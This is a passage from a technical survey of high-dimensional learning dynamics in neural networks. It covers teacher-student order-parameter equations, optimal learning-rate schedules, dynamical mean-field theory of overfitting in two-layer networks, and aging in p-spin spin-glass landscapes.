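For σ₀ = 0.4, which is close to the value for ReLU, the largest stable step at ε = 10⁻⁴ is 0.00125, so reaching the quadratic time scale takes at least 80 steps. At ε = 10⁻¹², where the quadratic and cubic scales are a factor of 10 apart, reaching the cubic scale takes at least 800 million steps. Separating the two scales by a factor of 100 requires ε = 10⁻²⁴, and reaching the cubic scale then takes at least 8 × 10¹⁸ steps. Berthier and colleagues gave up on observing higher degrees because it would take too many steps.

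Implicit methods, which use the rates of change at the end of each step, remain stable with larger steps. However, they must solve a system of equations for all the units at every step, and any error in ⟨a⟩ is still divided by ε in da/dt. The constrained equations of Gerbelot and Mourrat don't divide by ε, so their step size need not shrink with it. They have no known explicit solution, but they are much easier to integrate than the original system.

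### Stepwise learning without a fast second layer

In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that a student learns components in steps, including those of higher degree, but for a different model. Their teacher has r perpendicular directions of equal strength and an even activation function. The squared length of each student vector serves as its output weight, so there is no separate second layer to speed up. The student starts with weights of ordinary size and learns the constant component by a time of about 1/r, the quadratic one at a time of order 1, and all higher ones together by a time of order r, up to logarithmic factors. These times are separated by the number of teacher directions instead of ε.

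Here too, the components already learned constrain the later steps. Once the student has fitted the constant component, the total squared length of its vectors barely changes, so some weights can grow only if others shrink. Weight first moves into the space spanned by the teacher's vectors, then to the units that align with individual teacher vectors.

The proof uses weight decay and modifies gradient flow for a short interval. It requires at least N³ units, slightly more than N³ examples, and r roughly between (ln N)² and (ln N)³. Ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages in a much smaller experiment, with N = 100, r = 20, 250 units and 50,000 examples. This student learns all degrees from 4 upwards in one step, so the result does not test the sequence ε^(1/6), ε^(1/8) and so on that Berthier and colleagues predicted.

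## Structured inputs, attention and optimal schedules: cases that need numerical integration

Most of the closed equations so far assume inputs that vary equally in all directions and networks with a fixed number of hidden units. Without these assumptions, the equation for each overlap often contains a new overlap, which needs its own equation, and so on without end. Theorists must then truncate or compress the system before integrating it numerically, so the accuracy of the result depends on this reduction as well as on the integration.

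### Why correlated inputs produce a chain

For inputs with covariance matrix Σ, the error depends on the weighted overlaps B·ΣJ and J·ΣJ, as it does for Worschech and Rosenow's power-law inputs. The rates of change of these overlaps depend on overlaps weighted by Σ², whose rates depend on overlaps weighted by Σ³, and so on.

Patel and colleagues credit Yuki Yoshida and Masato Okada (2019) with showing that this chain ends only if Σ has finitely many distinct eigenvalues. We can then split J and B into one component for each eigenvalue λ_k and track the overlap R_k and the squared length Q_k within each component. Every weighted overlap is a sum of terms such as λ_kⁿR_k, so two order parameters per eigenvalue are enough. If all N eigenvalues differ, however, a student with N weights needs 2N order parameters, so the description is no simpler.

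### Replacing a curve with a straight line

Patel and colleagues face this problem in a model of multi-stage training. A fraction ρ of the input directions carries signal with variance 1, and the rest carry noise with a smaller variance Δ. In the first stage, a linear autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) finds the ρN directions in which P unlabelled inputs vary most. These directions then stay fixed. A perceptron student receives only the part of each new input that lies along them, while its teacher uses the true signal directions.

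With limited pretraining data, the learned directions tilt away from the signal by different angles. Let c be the squared cosine of one of these angles. The four retained order parameters are the student's overlap with the teacher and its squared length, each split into a signal part and a noise part. Along a learned direction, the signal part has weight c and the noise part 1 − c. The next overlaps in the chain have weight c², which no linear combination of c and 1 − c can reproduce for every c. The closure therefore replaces c² with the straight line that fits it best over the learned directions. Random matrix theory gives the coefficients of this line exactly.

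The closure would be exact if c took only two values, because a straight line can pass through any two points of a curve. This agrees with Yoshida and Okada's condition. With many values, all learned directions count equally in the fit, but training may concentrate the student's weights along directions where the fit is poor.

To check this, Patel and colleagues compared the approximate overlaps with the exact ones in simulations with 400, 800 and 1,600 inputs. After a brief initial phase, the relative error was small and decreased with N, roughly as 1/√N for the squared length and more slowly for the overlap with the teacher. They do not claim that the error vanishes at infinite N, but the integrated learning curves closely match simulations with 1,000 inputs.

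The curves compare supervised finetuning of the perceptron, which corrects each wrong decision, with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights only after an episode in which all T decisions are correct. An untrained student succeeds in one episode out of 64 for T = 6 and one out of 4,096 for T = 12, so reinforcement learning starts with a plateau.

For both methods, the final error falls as α^(−1/2), where α = P/N measures the amount of pretraining data. The lowest error that any student could reach with the learned directions has the same exponent, and for large α it has a formula:

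e = Δ√(1 − ρ)/[π(1 − Δ)√α].

With Δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, this is 1.6% at α = 4. When the labels are clean and the student's length is free to change, the final error of supervised finetuning is √2 times as large. Wrong labels leave an error that pretraining cannot remove. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the error approaches arccos(0.9)/π, or 14%.

Another formula describes behaviour that would be hard to recognise from a numerically integrated curve. If the student is rewarded for getting at least nine out of ten decisions right, its accuracy initially rises nine times as fast as under the all-correct rule. But with a constant learning rate and no constraint on the student's length, the error eventually falls only as 1/ln t. The error at t = 1,000 would not halve until t = 1,000,000, so the curve could easily seem to have levelled off.

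### Attention and the limits of truncation

Attention is the part of a language model that scores how relevant each token (a word or part of a word) is to the others. If vectors x₁ and x₂ of N numbers represent two tokens, their score is x₁ᵀSx₂/√N, where S is a learned matrix. In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026) study networks whose outputs depend on a fixed number of such scores. The rank of S grows with N, so a few hidden directions cannot describe it.

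Let S₁ be the student's matrix and S₂ the teacher's. In the tied version of the model, S₁ = WWᵀ, and training changes W. At large N the scores become Gaussian, so the error depends only on the traces of S₁², S₁S₂ and S₂², each divided by N. But the rates of change of these traces contain traces of products of three matrices, whose rates contain traces of products of four, and so on.

Even an endless chain can have an exact solution. In the simplest case, with one token, a linear output and squared error, the student obeys

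dS₁/dt = 2(S₁S₂ + S₂S₁) − 4S₁².

This is the Riccati equation of centred quadratic units, and its solution is known, so we can test the effect of truncating the chain by setting every trace with more than n factors to zero. Xu and colleagues show that, in this example, the truncated solutions are Taylor polynomials of the exact solution around t = 0.

For a concrete case, let S₂ be the identity matrix and let all eigenvalues of S₁ start at 0.1. The average eigenvalue should then rise to 1:

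| Time | Exact | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 3.12 |

Truncating the Taylor series preserves the initial slope and curvature but loses the levelling off at the end. Keeping more terms helps only up to t ≈ 0.96, when the student has reached 84% of the teacher's value. Beyond that time the series diverges, so no truncation is reliable.

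Xu and colleagues prove that the truncation error shrinks exponentially as n grows, provided weight decay is strong enough. In this example, their proof requires a decay strength of more than 16 times the teacher's largest eigenvalue. Weight decay would then shrink the student's eigenvalues at least twice as fast as the teacher could make them grow, so the student would learn nothing. They note that without this condition, the constants in the bound generally depend on the training time. The practical evidence comes from simulations with N = 400 and no weight decay, in which the truncated curves moved closer to the simulated ones as n increased. One of these simulations had two tokens and the softmax function that real attention layers use.

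A better choice of variables would not remove the difficulty. When S₂ is a multiple of the identity, each eigenvalue of S₁ follows its own S-shaped curve, and the trace averages these curves over the initial distribution, which can mix any number of different curves. Xu and colleagues prove that no fixed, finite set of variables can reproduce all these averages if the variables' starting values depend continuously on the distribution.

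They did derive a formula for the start of learning. If the student's matrix initially contains no information about the teacher's apart from the average eigenvalue, the informative part of the overlap grows at a rate proportional to the student's average eigenvalue times the variance of the teacher's eigenvalues. Since WWᵀ never has negative eigenvalues, its average eigenvalue is positive, and learning generally begins at once. This explains why, in the simulations, students with quadratic or cubic outputs learned when training changed W but remained stuck when it changed S₁ directly. The student needs about N² ln N examples to reach a definite overlap.

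### As many hidden units as inputs

Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, return to the committee machine but let the number of hidden units, K, grow in proportion to N. A student and teacher with 400 units each have 160,000 overlaps with one another. Rather than follow each overlap, they follow the distribution through the sums

Q_p = (1/K) Σᵢⱼ (Ωᵢⱼ)^p,

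where Ωᵢⱼ is the overlap between unit i of one network and unit j of the other. The sums for the student, the teacher and the pair together determine the error in the degree-p Hermite component of the output.

The student learns the linear component first, using about N/η examples. All other terms in the equation for Q₁ are smaller by powers of N, so the equation closes without any assumption about the distribution. In its solution, the linear part of the error after t examples is exp(−4ημ₁²t/N) times its initial value, where μ₁ is the linear Hermite coefficient of the activation function.

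Learning the quadratic component takes about N²/η examples, and its equation contains products of several overlaps that Q₁ and Q₂ do not determine in general. Zhou and colleagues assume that any small group of overlaps (other than a unit's overlap with itself) is jointly Gaussian, as it is at random initialization. Averages of longer products then reduce to averages of pairs, which leaves two closed equations for Q₂. They solve these equations numerically, but the height of the next plateau has an explicit formula. For ReLU units, the formulas show the error falling from about 0.68 to 0.0225 over the first two stages, a 97% reduction. Simulations with 400 units and 100 inputs match these values. Tanh units have no quadratic component, so they skip the second stage.

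The Gaussian assumption fails when student units begin to copy individual teacher units. With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, overlaps that are all Gaussian with variance 1/N contribute only 0.003 to Q₄. Once every student unit matches a teacher unit, the matched overlaps contribute 1, although they are only 1,000 of the million overlaps. A Gaussian distribution with the same Q₁ and Q₂ leaves out almost all of this contribution.

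Zhou and colleagues found no small closed system for this transition, but they could estimate when it begins. Let r be the lowest degree above 2 in the activation function's Hermite expansion, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. On the plateau, a single overlap ω grows at a rate proportional to ηω^(r−1)/(KN). The largest of a unit's K random overlaps starts at about √(ln K/K), so the usual escape integral gives a waiting time, in examples, proportional to

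K^(1+r/2)/[η(ln K)^((r−2)/2)].

Doubling a ReLU network's width and input dimension therefore makes the wait nearly eight times as long. Simulations at η = 0.1 followed this law for r from 3 to 6, in networks with up to 560 units and inputs.

This agreement was better than expected, because the first estimate of sampling noise required η to shrink as the network grows. Zhou and colleagues propose that the components already learned limit this noise, because when a random example disturbs the linear or quadratic fit, later examples restore it before the disturbance can build up. Assuming the student always stays exactly on the learned quadratic fit, this raises the largest usable learning rate for ReLU units by a factor of about 75. Measurements of how far the overlaps drift on the plateau support this assumption.

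They omit the terms in η², which causes an error of order η during the first two stages. The Gaussian assumption is supported only by the simulations and has no comparable error bound. For the period after specialisation, they tried a distribution with a Gaussian bulk and one spike of matched overlaps, which needs five variables. It reproduces training when every student unit already favours one teacher unit at the start, but it cannot describe how the units develop that preference.

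### Six variables and Euler's method

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* reduces the variables much further. Distillation trains a student to copy a teacher that is an imperfect version of a true network. All three networks here are committee machines with error-function units. The hidden units form two groups. Half of the variance of a teacher unit's input comes from a direction shared by its group, and half from a direction unique to that unit. The true network's units also contain a factor of strength δ that the teacher lacks.

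The full equations for 12 teacher units and eight student units would involve 132 overlaps. The paper instead assumes that all student units in a group behave alike and have no overlap with the teacher's private directions. This leaves three numbers per group: the overlap r with a teacher unit, the squared length q, and the overlap between two student units.

Euler's method then takes 1,500 steps of size 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.2. Each step estimates the averages from 2,000 random draws, although exact formulas exist for these units. Repeating the calculation with 500 and 8,000 draws to check the sampling error left the overall pattern unchanged.

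After every step, the program clips the variables to the range that the assumption allows. One limit, r ≤ √(q/2), can change the result even when the integration is exact. When the student and teacher have two units each, the unclipped equations would reach a perfect copy, r = q = 1, but the limit keeps r at or below about 0.71 when q = 1. With this limit, the paper's error formula gives a copying error of at least about 0.086, roughly half the error of a student with zero weights. More random draws would not reveal the problem, because the same limit applies in every run.

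The main conclusion does not depend on this limit. Training uses only the teacher's outputs, so δ cannot affect the student's weights or its copying error, with or without the reduction to six variables. Each combination of network sizes therefore needs only one integration for all values of δ. Within the reduced model, the paper also proves that the student's error on the true task increases with δ, at a rate roughly proportional to the number of units in the true network. At δ = 0.15 with 12 units, the true error exceeds the copying error by about 0.27.

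### Optimising the schedule

Order-parameter equations are also useful for choosing how to train. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* writes them as

dQ/dα = f(Q, u),

where Q now stands for all the order parameters and u is a control that can change during training. The control can be the learning rate, the probability of switching off hidden units at random (dropout), or the choice of which task to practise next. The aim is to find the schedule u(α) with the lowest final error.

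Mignacco and Mori use two kinds of method. A direct method divides the training time into intervals and treats the control in each interval as an unknown. With 100 intervals, a standard optimiser has to choose 100 numbers. An indirect method uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, which adds a vector p of sensitivities. Each component of p measures how much a small change in one order parameter now would change the final error. The sensitivities obey

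dp/dα = −(∂f/∂Q)ᵀp,

and at the end of training they equal the derivatives of the error. A common way to solve the problem is to guess a schedule, integrate Q forwards and p backwards, adjust u at every time to reduce p·f, and repeat until the schedule stops changing. Pontryagin's conditions are necessary but not always sufficient, so the procedure can settle on a schedule that is only locally best.

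For the linear student with noisy labels, we can find the best learning-rate schedule by hand. The error obeys dε/dα = −η(2 − η)ε + η²σ²/2, and it falls fastest at

η = 2ε/(2ε + σ²).

Since the error is the only variable here, a lower error now can never lead to a higher one later, and the fastest decrease at each moment also gives the best final result. Integrating the equation with this η gives

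α = ln(ε₀/ε) + (σ²/2)(1/ε − 1/ε₀).

Late in training η approaches 1/α, the annealing schedule with p = 1. With σ = 1 and a student that starts from zero weights, the schedule compares with the best constant rate as follows:

| Examples divided by N | Best constant η | Error at constant η | Error with the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.066 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.0089 | 0.0052 |

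The schedule lowers the final error by 15% in the first case and 42% in the second.

With several order parameters, the best choice at each moment may not be the best overall. On the committee machine's plateau, for example, reducing η lowers the error immediately but delays specialisation. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* therefore optimises the whole schedule and checks the underlying equations against simulations.

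Patel and colleagues use the simpler, moment-by-moment rule in most of their calculations. At each Euler step, the predicted gain in accuracy is bη + aη², where η is the learning rate. When a is negative and b is positive, the gain is largest at η = −b/(2a), and the program uses that value or 1, whichever is smaller. With these rates, they search numerically for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation among pretraining, supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning.

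They give no formula for the best division of computation. In the numerical results, pretraining receives the largest share, noisier labels shift computation towards reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning's share first rises and then falls as the budget grows. Pretraining's large share partly reflects the assumptions about how much computation each stage uses. With 1,000 pretraining updates and T = 6, adding one pretraining example per input dimension takes as much computation as 833 units of finetuning time.

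## A two-layer network trained repeatedly on the same data

A fixed training set, like correlated inputs, leads to an infinite chain of overlaps, weighted by powers of A, the correlation matrix of the training inputs. In the 1990s, theorists could handle this chain exactly for linear students but needed approximations for nonlinear ones. Montanari and Urbani later used dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) to follow a nonlinear student from the start of training until it had memorised its noisy labels. They combined numerical integration with asymptotic formulas and found that a wide student learns the teacher long before it fits the noise.

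### Fixed training sets in the 1990s

Sollich and Barber, in *Online learning from finite training sets*, studied a linear student that repeatedly draws single examples from a fixed set, at any learning rate η. Instead of following the weighted overlaps one by one, they followed functions such as

(J − B)·exp(hA)(J − B),

whose derivatives with respect to h, taken at h = 0, give the overlaps for every power of A. The equations for these functions close. Their solution is exact for large N, but it is a formula for the Laplace transform of the error, which is an integral over the whole learning curve. The final error follows from it directly, while the error at a particular time requires a numerical inversion.

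According to the formula, the error contains an extra, slowly decaying term when η is above 2/(√α + 1/√α − 1), where α = P/N. For α = 4, this threshold is η = 1.33. At still higher η, the extra term sets the speed of convergence. No expansion in small η could have found this effect. Simulations with only 50 inputs confirmed the calculated curves.

*Online learning from finite training sets in nonlinear networks*, by Sollich and Barber, treats the committee machine by sorting the eigenvalues of A into about ten groups and tracking the overlaps within each group. The resulting equations are exact for linear students and for infinite training sets. Otherwise, they rely on the assumption that the hidden units' inputs stay Gaussian on the training examples, which repeated training on them does not guarantee.

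With one hidden unit and little noise, the integrated curves matched simulations down to about three examples per weight. With two hidden units, they matched only early in training. The theory predicted that the student would always specialise in the end, but simulated students stayed on the plateau far longer, even when the labels were noise-free and there should have been enough examples to determine the teacher. Sollich and Barber checked their assumptions to find the cause. Differences between runs shrank with N as expected, but the distribution of a hidden unit's inputs was clearly not Gaussian.

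Xiong and Saad, in *Noise, Regularizers and Unrealizable Scenarios in On-line Learning From Restricted Training Sets*, therefore tracked the full joint distribution, over the training set, of the student's and teacher's hidden-unit inputs and the label noise. The equation for this distribution does not close either. To close it, they assumed that all student weights compatible with the current overlaps and distribution are equally likely, and averaged over them with the replica method. This would have required solving a large system of nonlinear equations at every time step, so they simplified the result for large α. Even then, the calculation for two student and two teacher units would have required tens of thousands of variables, so they also assumed that the student's hidden-unit inputs are Gaussian for each value of the teacher's inputs and the noise. The overall distribution can still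 be non-Gaussian under this assumption.

The integrated curves for this case, with 20 examples per input dimension and clean labels, agreed well with simulations with 5,000 inputs, including during specialisation. When the labels were noisy, the theory was least accurate around the end of the plateau, and Xiong and Saad concluded that it could not reliably predict the best time to stop training. They also wanted a formula linking the best weight decay to the noise level, but they could solve their equations only numerically, which did not give them one.

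### A simpler network instead of simpler equations

DMFT needs no assumption about which weights are likely, because it tracks the student's whole history. Montanari and Urbani cite a proof for a broad class of gradient-based methods by Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*. The exact equations are hard to analyse for a wide two-layer network, so Montanari and Urbani changed the network instead of approximating the equations.

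The student has the same form as in Berthier and colleagues' work, with m hidden units, weight vectors Jᵢ of length 1 and output (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(Jᵢ·ξ). The teacher again has a single direction B, but its labels now have noise of variance τ². Both layers follow gradient flow on the squared error over P fixed examples. The data ratio α is now P/(mN), the number of examples per first-layer weight. All output weights start at the same value a₀, which counts as small if it stays fixed as m grows and large if it equals γ₀√m for a constant γ₀.

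For each of the P training examples, the student's error is a random function of its weights. Montanari and Urbani replace these functions with Gaussian random functions that have the same means and covariances. In the real network, the quadratic part of a unit's output depends on N² products of pairs of input components, all computed from the same N numbers, whereas the Gaussian version uses independent random numbers in place of the products. This replacement doesn't change the test error for given weights, which depends only on the means and covariances, but it may change the path the weights take during training.

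The activation function σ now matters only through h(q), the average of σ(x)σ(x′) over two standard normal variables x and x′ with correlation q. This function equals the sum over k of σ_k²q^k, where σ_k are the Hermite coefficients of σ.

For general starting weights, the DMFT equations contain about m² functions of two times. But if the output weights start equal and the vectors Jᵢ start in random directions, all units have the same statistics, and the solution keeps this symmetry. Six functions are then enough: the output weight a, the overlap with the teacher s = Jᵢ·B, and four functions of two times. These four are a correlation and a response function for a unit with itself, and the same pair for two different units. The width m is only a parameter in these equations, so a wider student needs no more variables, but it does need longer runs because the times of interest grow with m.

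### From feature learning to overfitting

Suppose that the teacher uses the student's activation function, with h(q) = 0.9q + q³/6, and that α = 0.3 and τ = 0.3. Its output then has a linear component of strength 0.9 and a cubic one of strength 1/6. For a small initial output weight, the integrated curves at increasing m show three stages:

| Time | Output weight a | Overlap s | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
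| Order 1 | Order 1 | Rises towards 1 | Training and test error fall together |
| Between 1 and m | Grows, but stays well below √m | Stays high | A small gap opens |
| Order m and later | Grows to order √m | Falls to order 1/√m | Training error goes to zero, test error rises |

At times of order 1, the DMFT equations reduce to two ordinary differential equations as m grows:

ds/dt = αa(1 − s²)[h′(s) − a s h′(s²)]

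da/dt = α[h(s) − a h(s²)].

Apart from the factor α, these are the equations of Berthier and colleagues for a student whose units are all alike and whose layers learn at the same speed. The student approaches a = s = 1, where it matches the teacher exactly. With a₀ = 1, the test error falls from about 0.58 to 0.045, which is half the noise variance and the lowest test error any student can achieve.

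Montanari and Urbani proved that the original network, without the Gaussian approximation, follows these two equations up to a time of order (ln m)^(1/3). *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) gives conditions under which a finite network stays close to an infinitely wide one at all times. The main condition is that the infinitely wide network's excess error on new inputs falls fast enough. If it falls faster than 1/t², the number of units, examples and training steps needed to reach a given error grows only as a power of the input dimension and the inverse error. After a student reaches a low error on new inputs, that error can still rise if the student keeps training on a fixed set of noisy examples.

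Montanari and Urbani calculated the next correction in 1/m to find when the two equations stop being accurate for their student. At late times, the correction adds a* t/m to the output weight, where a* is a positive constant. It is no longer small when t is of order m, which suggests that the feature-learning description stops being accurate around that time. This is an extrapolation, since they derived the correction for times of order 1.

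### Why noise takes so long to fit

The student's output is an average over m units, and each unit can fit only a little of the noise because it has N first-layer weights and there are P = αmN noise values. With the best choice of weights, the average product of a unit's output and the noise is of order τ√(N/P) = τ/√(αm). For the whole student to reproduce the noise, this average multiplied by a must be comparable to τ², so a must be of order τ√(αm). Montanari and Urbani obtain the same √m scaling from a theorem by Peter Bartlett (1996) that bounds how well a network can fit random labels when its output weights have a given size.

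The output weights also grow slowly. In the paper's units of time, a changes at a rate of α times the average product of a unit's output and the student's remaining error. If the labels are pure noise, this rate is at most of order τ√(α/m), and a needs a time of order m to reach √m. For pure noise, Montanari and Urbani also derived the constant factor:

a ≈ τ√α E t/√m for times between √m and m.

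Here −E is the level at which gradient flow on a spin glass, a random landscape that physicists have studied since the 1990s, settles. An explicit expression for E is known when the activation function has one nonlinear component, but not when it has several. For the cubic component above, E = 2/3, so with τ = 0.6 and α = 0.3 the output weight grows as 0.22t/√m. The numerically integrated curves approach this line.

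With a teacher, the output weight grows even more slowly at first. Through the correction a*t/m alone, it would take a time of order m^(3/2) to reach √m, so its growth must speed up for overfitting to begin at times of order m. It does speed up in the integrated curves, but Montanari and Urbani write that their numerical solutions do not determine the precise scaling of this transition. They expect the output weight to reach a given fraction of √m at a time proportional to m.

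They proved a weaker result about the original network. If the activation function and its slope are bounded, the output weights grow at most linearly with time, and the gap between test and training error is at most a constant times (a₀ + a₁t)²/√m, where a₁ does not depend on m. Overfitting therefore cannot begin before a time of order m^(1/4). Ignoring constants, this time is 10 for m = 10,000, whereas the DMFT analysis suggests 10,000.

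Montanari and Urbani compared the integrated curves with simulations of two-layer networks with 200 inputs, trained by stochastic gradient descent with the values of α, τ and h used above. Although the curves assume Gaussian errors and gradient flow, they describe the networks' output weights and both errors well. The comparison between widths keeps α fixed, so a network with twice as many units also trains on twice as many examples. The later overfitting of wider students is therefore not an effect of width alone.

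### How the student loses the feature

As a grows, s falls, but the student retains part of what it learned from the teacher. Its linear component depends on a·s, and its cubic component on a·s³. If a rises from 1 to 10 while s falls from 1 to 0.1, the linear component is unchanged but the cubic component falls to 1% of its earlier size. The units' directions are then almost free to fit the noise.

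A student that starts with large output weights never learns the cubic component at all. At times of order 1/m, its equations are linear and have an exact solution. In the example,

s = [1 − exp(−0.9αγ₀²mt)]/(γ₀√m),

so the student learns the linear component and stops at as = 1. At times of order 1, the vectors Jᵢ move a long way, but perpendicular to B. The training error falls as the student fits the noise, while the test error stays at

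½(τ² + 1/6 + γ₀²/6).

For γ₀ = 1 this error is 0.21, almost five times the 0.045 that a student with small initial weights reaches before it starts to overfit. That student's final error follows nearly the same formula, with γ₀ replaced by the final value of a/√m, so it is at least 0.128, almost three times its lowest error. Stopping early reduces the error, as it does for the linear student, but it also keeps the two-layer student from losing its feature, which the linear student doesn't have.

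Numerical integration also showed a finite-width effect that is absent from the limiting formulas. When the activation function has a quadratic component, students with large initial output weights end with a lower test error at moderate m than at infinite m, and the difference shrinks roughly as 1/√m. Without a quadratic component, the error approaches its limit from above, roughly as 1/m. Montanari and Urbani suggest that the small overlap s at finite m lets the student learn part of the quadratic component, but they leave the calculation to future work.

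### A fast error and a slow weight

Because the output weights change so slowly, the rest of the network may have time to settle at each stage. To test this, Montanari and Urbani froze the output weights at γ√m and trained only the first layer. The training error then levels off at a value e*(γ), which falls as γ increases and reaches zero at a threshold γ*. When they let the output weights change and plotted the training error against a/√m, the curves for increasing m approached e*(γ). In other words,

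training error at time t ≈ e*(a(t)/√m)

once a/√m starts to change. The relation seems to hold for both small and large initial output weights, and a similar one holds for the test error. It also explains where training ends: a/√m rises to about γ*, roughly the smallest value at which gradient flow can fit the noise, and then stops.

Montanari and Urbani found the threshold numerically. For a fixed γ, they integrated the limiting equations at several values of α and recorded how long the training error took to fall below 10⁻⁷ of the noise variance. This time diverged roughly as the inverse square of the distance between α and the threshold, so they located the threshold by fitting that law. At times of order 1, the nonlinear part of the teacher acts as additional noise for a student with large output weights. The threshold for any teacher is therefore exactly the threshold for noise of variance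 1, multiplied by the combined standard deviation of the noise and the nonlinear part. In the example, this standard deviation is √(0.09 + 1/6) = 0.51, compared with 0.3 for the noise alone.

The integrated curves are consistent with an exact equality between training error and a function of the output weight at infinite width, but the paper leaves the question open, and it appears to remain so. The equality could fail if the first layer kept a memory of its earlier path, as aging systems do.

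*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) makes progress on the late stage of training for quadratic units. It derives high-dimensional equations for gradient flow on a fixed data set with weight decay, and argues that, after a simplification, they reduce to Oja's flow, the matrix Riccati equation whose exact solution appeared earlier. Its evidence for overfitting during training is numerical.

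### Forgetting without overfitting

A student can also lose a feature without fitting any noise. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, observed this in students trained only on fresh examples, whose test error kept falling. In the limit of large networks, the paper's equations for a and s match the two above (up to the unit of time), except that the teacher's output function may differ from the student's.

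If the linear components of teacher and student have the same sign but their quadratic components have opposite signs, the student's quadratic component, proportional to as², adds to the error once the student aligns with the teacher. Raising a and lowering s while keeping their product constant shrinks this quadratic component and preserves the linear one. The error falls as the overlap falls towards zero, but it ends higher than it would if the student could learn the whole teacher.

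Imai and colleagues proved that this happens if the initial output weights are large enough. The overlap then falls as t^(−1/3) and the output weights grow as t^(1/3), so at late times each doubling of the output weights takes eight times as long as the one before. The slopes of the integrated curves are close to these exponents.

The proof uses singular perturbation theory, which requires a small parameter, but the equations contain none. Imai and colleagues first integrated the equations and saw that s changes quickly while a changes slowly, the reverse of the case that Berthier and colleagues studied. They then introduced a small parameter to represent this separation and proved the result in the limit where the parameter goes to zero. In simulations of real networks with 10,000 inputs and up to 1,000 hidden units, the overlap gradually decayed while the output weights grew, but the runs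 lasted only 10,000 steps, too few to show whether the overlap eventually reaches zero.

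## Where gradient flow ends in rough loss landscapes

DMFT equations describe a network at any fixed time. To find where training ends, theorists usually have to make an assumption about how the solution behaves at late times. The best-known one comes from the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets, and says that the system eventually loses memory of every state it has passed through, however slowly it moves. For one family of random landscapes, this assumption gives a late-time solution that numerical integration confirms. It also led to an explicit threshold for finding a hidden teacher. In closely related landscapes, however, longer integrations have contradicted the assumption.

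### Slowing down without stopping

The pure p-spin model is gradient flow on a random polynomial. Its state is a unit vector J with N components. The energy E(J) sums all products of p different components, each multiplied by a random Gaussian coefficient. At large N, only the covariance of the energies matters. For two points with overlap q, it is f(q)/N, where f(q) = q^p/2. If p is 3 or more, the number of local minima grows exponentially with N.

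A radial force μ keeps J on the sphere. At a stationary point, the curvatures of the landscape (the eigenvalues of the Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives) follow a semicircular distribution between μ − 2√f″(1) and μ + 2√f″(1). The point is a minimum if the lower end is above zero, and a saddle with many downhill directions if it is below zero. At μ = 2√f″(1) the point is marginal, meaning it is a minimum with some almost flat directions.

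Every term in E has degree p, so μ = −pE at a stationary point. All marginal points therefore have the same energy,

E_th = −√(2(p − 1)/p),

which is −1.155 for p = 3. Typical stationary points above this threshold energy are saddles, and typical ones below it are minima.

In 1993 Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan found a late-time solution of the DMFT equations for this model. *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (Folena and Zamponi, 2023) lists its main features. The energy approaches E_th, but the system never becomes stationary. Instead it ages, changing more slowly the older it gets. In the pure 3-spin model, the correlation C(t, s) = J(t)·J(s) depends at late times only on the ratio t/s, so a system of age 1,000 takes ten times as long as one of age 100 to lose the same amount of correlation.

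Cugliandolo and Kurchan assumed that C(t, s) falls to zero as t grows, for every fixed s. Physicists call this weak ergodicity breaking, because the system never reaches equilibrium but eventually loses its correlation with any earlier state. The assumption makes the equations solvable by splitting the memory integrals into two parts. The first part covers recent intervals of fixed length, over which J hardly moves and the response to a push depends only on how long ago it occurred. The second part contains the rest of the response, which changes on a time scale that grows with the system's age and whose total over any such interval goes to zero.

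*DYNAMITE* gives a short argument for how fast the energy falls. At a small height ε above the threshold energy, the lower end of the semicircle is below zero by an amount proportional to ε, so the fraction of downhill directions is proportional to ε^(3/2). If the time needed to descend further is inversely proportional to this fraction, then ε falls as t^(−2/3). The integrated energy of the pure 3-spin model converges to the predicted value with the same exponent.

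The memoryless assumption gives a final energy for any covariance function f:

E_th = −[f′(1) − f(1)]/√f″(1) − f(1)√f″(1)/f′(1).

This formula gives the constant in Montanari and Urbani's growth law for the output weights of a student that fits pure noise. For their cubic component, f(q) = q³/6, and the formula gives −2/3. If the activation function has several nonlinear components, f contains several powers of q, and the landscape is called mixed.

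### A teacher hidden in the landscape

The p-spin model contains nothing to learn, but one can hide a signal in it that plays the part of the teacher. In the spiked matrix-tensor model, the student receives two noisy records of a hidden unit vector B. One is a matrix built from products of pairs of B's components, with noise variance Δ₂. The other is a tensor, an array with p indices, built from products of p components, with noise variance Δ_p. With m = J·B for the overlap with the teacher, the loss is

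random noise − m²/(2Δ₂) − m^p/(pΔ_p).

The noise is itself a random landscape, with covariance function

Q(q) = q²/(2Δ₂) + q^p/(pΔ_p).

A random student starts with m close to zero. For p ≥ 3, the tensor's pull towards B is proportional to m^(p−1), so at first only the matrix pulls the student noticeably towards B. The tensor also makes the landscape rough. In *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019) calculated when gradient flow finds B despite this roughness.

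They assumed that the student first follows the aging solution towards marginal minima that have no overlap with B. They then gave it a tiny overlap and asked whether that overlap grows. If m changes very slowly, the old part of the response drops out of the equations, which leaves

dm/dt = [Q″(0) + Q″(1)r − μ] m,

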